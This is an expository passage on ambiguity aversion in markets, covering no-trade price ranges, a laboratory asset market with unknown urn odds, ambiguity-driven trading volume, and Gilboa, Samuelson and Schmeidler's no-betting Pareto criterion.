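The absence of trade is fairly weak evidence, because people gain little by trading on small disagreements. If the two people in the example were sure of 49% and 51%, each would value the chance to trade at only about 0.02 on wealth of 100, so even a small trading cost would stop them. Costs are a poorer explanation when people are sure of 40% and 60%, since the trade is then worth about 2 to each. But even people with exact beliefs may suspect that anyone offering a bet knows something they don't, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein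 argued about Ellsberg's urns, and so might refuse both sides.

The theorem also holds for Bewley's rule, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something better under every prior. When the status quo is a sure amount, Bewley's rule and maxmin accept the same bets. They differ when the person already bears risk. For example, suppose a person has 120 in state 1 and 80 in state 2, has priors for state 1 ranging from 25% to 55%, and can trade claims on state 1 at 0.40. Under maxmin, they sell claims until they have 96 in both states. Under Bewley's rule, they do not trade, because selling is better at 25% and buying is better at 55%. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, model a market of traders who follow Bewley's rule. Their model reduces to an ordinary expected-utility market if each trader has only one prior.

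### Prices at which an investor does nothing

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang had already found a range of prices at which a single investor would not trade. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (1992), the investor divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one, and maximizes Choquet expected utility with a convex capacity. The investor can also sell the uncertain asset short, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their value falls.

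For example, a share will be worth 100 if a product succeeds and 20 if it fails, and the investor's capacity is 0.3 for each result. Choquet's method gives the better payoff its capacity and the worse payoff the rest:

- buying a share is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44
- selling one short costs 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76

The investor buys below 44, sells short above 76, and does not trade at prices in between. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) write the two ends of this range as *I*(*X*) and −*I*(−*X*), where *I* is the Choquet value and *X* is the share's payoff. Dow and Werlang show that the range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty. With capacities of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it runs from 36 to 84.

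Risk aversion alone doesn't produce such a range. An investor who gives each result an even chance expects the share to be worth 60. At a price of 59, even a very cautious investor buys a tiny amount, because the expected gain shrinks in proportion to the amount bought, while the risk, measured by variance, shrinks with its square. So this investor holds no position only when the price is exactly 60, as long as their other wealth doesn't depend on the product.

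The smooth model doesn't produce a range of prices either. For very small stakes, its curve is almost a straight line, so the investor acts on the average probability in the second-order belief, just as someone with an exact probability would. Observing a range would therefore be evidence for maxmin or Choquet in particular, but investors could still be ambiguity averse without one.

Dow and Werlang's range is a natural explanation for why most households own no shares, but pessimism could also explain it, because ordinary savers rarely sell short. Someone who is sure that the product has only a 20% chance of success values the share at 36, so they won't buy at 50 and have no easy way to bet against it. An ambiguity-averse investor wouldn't trade at that price either. Researchers can therefore use non-participation to tell the two views apart only if they can offer people the other side of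 the trade or measure their attitudes separately, as the surveys of investors did.

### A laboratory market with unknown odds

Market prices can't show Ellsberg's pattern directly. If tickets paying 100 on red and 100 on black from the unknown urn each sold for 40, anyone could buy one of each for 80 and be sure of collecting 100. Traders would keep doing so until the two prices added up to 100. This would happen even if no trader's own valuations added up to 100, so a researcher has to look at which tickets each trader holds.

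Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, did this with a market version of the three-colour urn. Their 2006 draft, *Ambiguity and Asset Prices*, describes nine sessions of 24 to 29 people. The urn held 18 balls of types X, Y and Z, and each type had a security that paid 100 units of play money if the next ball matched it. People traded the securities for 15 to 25 minutes through an electronic order book before the experimenters drew a ball. They then received new securities and traded again, for at least eight periods. At the end, they exchanged their play money for dollars, earning about $45 on average, with a range from nothing to about $125.

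In seven sessions, participants knew how many balls were of one type but not how the rest were split between the other types. The experimenters didn't put drawn balls back, to keep participants from gradually learning the mix by watching the draws. The other two sessions repeated two of the seven with the same draws and supplies, but participants knew the urn's full composition.

The experimenters issued unequal numbers of the securities, giving each person an average of 2.5 of X, 5 of Z and 7.5 of Y. The group as a whole was therefore richest if the ball was Y, so somebody had to bear the uncertainty about the draw.

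Bossaerts and colleagues assume that traders follow alpha-maxmin and consider every split of the ambiguous balls possible, as in the kinked model that Dembo and colleagues tested. With α above ½, a trader avoids ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities whenever the ratio of their prices lies between

(1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α)

With α = 0.6, the trader holds equal amounts at price ratios from 2/3 to 3/2. With α = 0.75, the range is from 1/3 to 3, and with α = 1 the trader holds equal amounts at any prices. A trader with an exact belief holds equal amounts only if the price ratio equals their own odds.

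The most averse traders can therefore avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities. They have no *direct* influence on the relative price of these securities, since a small change in that price wouldn't change what they hold. But other traders have to hold the remaining securities. The table gives an invented example in which Y and Z are ambiguous and three quarters of the traders hold equal amounts of them.

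| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average supply per person | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Each trader who avoids ambiguity | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Each of the others | 2.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |

The other traders are heavily overexposed to Y, and they will accept this only if Y is cheap and Z is expensive. They also now hold less Z than X. If everyone agreed on the odds and ignored ambiguity, X, the scarcest security, would have the highest price relative to its chance of paying. Here Z's relative price can be higher, even though the market as a whole contains twice as much Z as X. Bossaerts and colleagues present this as an answer to the argument that biased investors don't affect prices because better-informed or less biased investors set them.

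In the sessions the experimenters examined most closely, holdings changed as the theory predicts. When people knew the odds, most of them held the securities in roughly the proportions in which they were issued. When people didn't know the odds, many held equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities, and the others held more extreme mixes. Buyers' and sellers' offers were also generally far apart, unlike in markets with known odds. One would expect this gap if some traders had a range of prices at which they wouldn't trade.

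The evidence from prices is more mixed. In the three sessions where X and Y were ambiguous, prices relative to chances had the usual order, with X highest and Y lowest. Both theories allow this. Of the four sessions where Y and Z were ambiguous, two had the usual order and two had no clear order between X and Z. One of the sessions without a clear order had a matching session with known odds, which did have the usual order. This is a good comparison because the draws and supplies were the same, but it is only one pair of sessions.

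The price results also depend on the probabilities the researcher assigns to the ambiguous balls. Bossaerts and colleagues began with an even split and updated it by Bayes' rule after each draw. When they instead kept the split even throughout, the anomaly in three of the four sessions was between Y and Z. Their prices looked about equal relative to their probabilities, even though Y was in greater supply.

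They concede in the draft that differing beliefs could also explain the prices and holdings. But they argue that beliefs would then have to vary with the supply of securities in just the right way, and that there is no obvious reason for this to happen. They call for further experiments to separate the two explanations.

The cluster of equal holdings is better evidence for ambiguity than the prices are. Traders who thought the ambiguous colours equally likely should have bought more of whichever security was cheaper, and traders with other exact beliefs should have held many different mixes. But a trader who treats market prices as the best available estimate of the odds will also hold equal amounts, because at those odds neither security looks underpriced. The sessions with known odds don't rule out this explanation, since nobody there needed to learn the odds from prices.

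Bossaerts and colleagues also report that people who avoided ambiguity tended to avoid risk. They suggest that this could help explain why shares in fast-growing companies have historically earned less than shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets or profits. If only people who tolerate both ambiguity and risk buy the fast-growing companies' shares, they won't demand much extra return. But part of the correlation in the experiment is automatic, because the researchers measured risk-taking by how much a person's final wealth varied between the three states, and holding unequal amounts of two securities makes wealth vary more.

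A later experiment, *On Booms That Never Bust*, used a type of market in which prices often rise far above an asset's underlying value and then crash. Prices tended to be lower when that value was ambiguous than when its odds were known. Bubbles formed in both cases but crashed only when the odds were known. The lower prices fit ambiguity aversion, but traders who each had an exact but pessimistic estimate would also have paid less.

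### Heavy trading and steady prices

When a company announces its earnings, investors often trade heavily even if the share price barely moves. Economists first explained this by differences in investors' beliefs. Suppose the two people in the opening example hear the same news and interpret it in opposite ways, so the first moves from 40% to 60% and the second from 60% to 40%. The price stays at 0.5, but they swap positions, and 40 claims on each state change hands.

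*Trading Ambiguity* (Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon, 2023) reviews several models of how people trade on news. In one by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, trade can't occur unless the price changes. In one by Eugene Kandel and Neil Pearson, trade can occur without a price change if people disagree beforehand about what the news is likely to be. Henry Cao and Hui Ou-Yang's model also produces substantial trade with little or no price change, because after the news people have different estimates of both the average payoff and its variance.

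Mukerji and colleagues produce the same pattern with no disagreement at all. Their investors share the same beliefs about two uncertain assets, are unsure of each asset's average return, and differ only in how much they dislike that ambiguity. They follow a version of the smooth model. With a single uncertain asset, the amount invested would be

(μ − *R*) / (θ · (σ² + η*m*²))

where μ is the asset's expected return, *R* the safe return, σ² the total variance and *m*² the part of it that comes from not knowing the average return. θ measures aversion to risk and η measures aversion to ambiguity.

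Suppose two uncorrelated assets have the same expected return and a variance of 0.04 each, but *m*² is 0.0016 for one and 0.0006 for the other. An investor with η = 0 holds equal amounts of both. An investor with η = 12 holds 80% as much of the more ambiguous asset as of the other. If an announcement halves *m*² for both assets, which also slightly lowers their total variances, that figure rises to 89%. The second investor then trades with the first to reach the new mix.

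In this model, therefore, the price moves if the news is surprising, while the volume depends on how much ambiguity the news removes or adds. Nobody would trade if everyone disliked ambiguity equally. In a simulation of 1,000 announcements, between 2% and 3% of the supply changed hands whether the price moved a lot or a little.

News can also increase ambiguity, as the result of the Brexit vote may have done. More ambiguity-averse investors then move to safer assets, and trading grows with the size of the shock, up to a point. Consistent with this, Dimmock and colleagues found that American shareholders whose choices about coloured balls showed more ambiguity aversion were more likely to sell during the 2008–09 financial crisis. If shareholders differed only in their exact beliefs about shares, their selling wouldn't obviously be linked to those choices.

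Portfolios alone can't settle the question because, under this formula, an investor with no aversion to ambiguity who believes that the variance is σ² + η*m*² would invest exactly the same amount as an ambiguity-averse one. Mukerji and colleagues reply that researchers can estimate *m*² from past returns and η from urn choices, so their explanation is easier to test than one in which each person has a private belief. They add that variances are easier to learn from data than average returns, so mistaken beliefs about the variance should fade. This argument is weaker if the variance keeps changing, though they cite evidence that such changes are too small to matter much.

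The table compares the two explanations for each kind of observation. It assumes that trading is free unless stated otherwise.

| Observation | Different exact beliefs | Ambiguity within each person | Why it can be hard to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with safe wealth don't bet | Only if their beliefs are the same | Yes, under maxmin, if their sets share a prior | Costs, or fear that the other side knows more |
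| An investor neither buys nor sells short over a range of prices | No | Yes under maxmin or Choquet, no under the smooth model | Pessimists who can't sell short also stay out |
| Heavy trading with little price change | Yes, if people read the news differently | Yes, if they differ in ambiguity aversion | Volume alone fits both |
| An uncertain asset is cheap | Yes, if people are pessimistic on average | Yes | The price alone fits both |
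| Many people hold equal amounts of two ambiguous assets at unequal prices | Only if their odds match the prices | Yes, under the kinked model | People may learn the odds from prices |

Both explanations can be true at once. Two people whose ranges of probabilities don't overlap disagree enough to bet, even though each is still unsure. Mukerji and colleagues also mention a 2022 result by Jan Werner that ambiguity can create apparent disagreement. People with the same set of priors may act on different priors from that set because they have different risks to hedge, and then trade as if they disagreed.

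### Whether a bet makes people better off

Economists usually approve of a voluntary trade that harms nobody else, because both sides prefer it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, contrast swapping an apple for a banana, which leaves both people better off, with a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. Each has a dollar, and neither minds risk, so they bet everything. Both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right, and one of them will end up with nothing. This is a market version of the spurious unanimity that troubles social planners.

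Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter test. A trade counts as an improvement only if

- everyone involved prefers it under their own beliefs, and
- there is some single belief under which everyone involved would prefer it.

The trade at the start of this section fails. The first person gains from holding 80 in state 1 and 120 in state 2 only if the chance of state 1 is below about 45%, and the second gains from the opposite position only if it is above about 55%. If the chance is in fact 50%, each person's position is worth a sure 98.

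If risk-averse people start with sure amounts of wealth, no pure bet between them can make all of them better off under one shared belief. Each would prefer the bet only if it raised their expected wealth under that belief, but a bet only moves wealth between them, so it can't raise everyone's.

People with different beliefs can still make trades that don't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but is willing to put up the million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on any chance from 30% to 90%, because it moves the risk to somebody who minds it less.

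A regulator could apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, by taking the trade and a reasonable utility function for each party and calculating whether any shared belief would justify the deal. A trade that fails also reveals more about the traders' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that someone who has seen people accept such a trade can design a bet that at least two of them would accept from any safe position, and could charge a fee for it. A trade that passes, like Agnes and Barry's, doesn't show that the parties disagree.

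The test is lenient because the shared belief need not resemble anyone's actual belief. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Each gives up a sure 2 for an investment that pays Abigail 3 and Bart nothing in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and both of them 4 in state 3. If the three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, so the deal passes, even though both are certain that state 3 won't happen. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only weighted averages of people's actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues answer that if at least one person is wrong, everyone might be. But they admit that adding an imaginary state in which everybody prospers could make any bet pass, so the regulator must be careful about which states to include.

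They are cautious about policy, but are troubled that two pension funds might gamble their members' savings against each other. They suggest that rules against trades close to pure betting could reasonably start from their test. How much ordinary trading such rules should cover depends partly on why people trade. If investors trade stock after an earnings announcement because they disagree about what it means, much of that trading may be betting. Mukerji and colleagues propose instead that these investors hold the same belief but differ in how much ambiguity they can tolerate. If so, the trades share out the ambiguity, and a rule against them would make people worse off.
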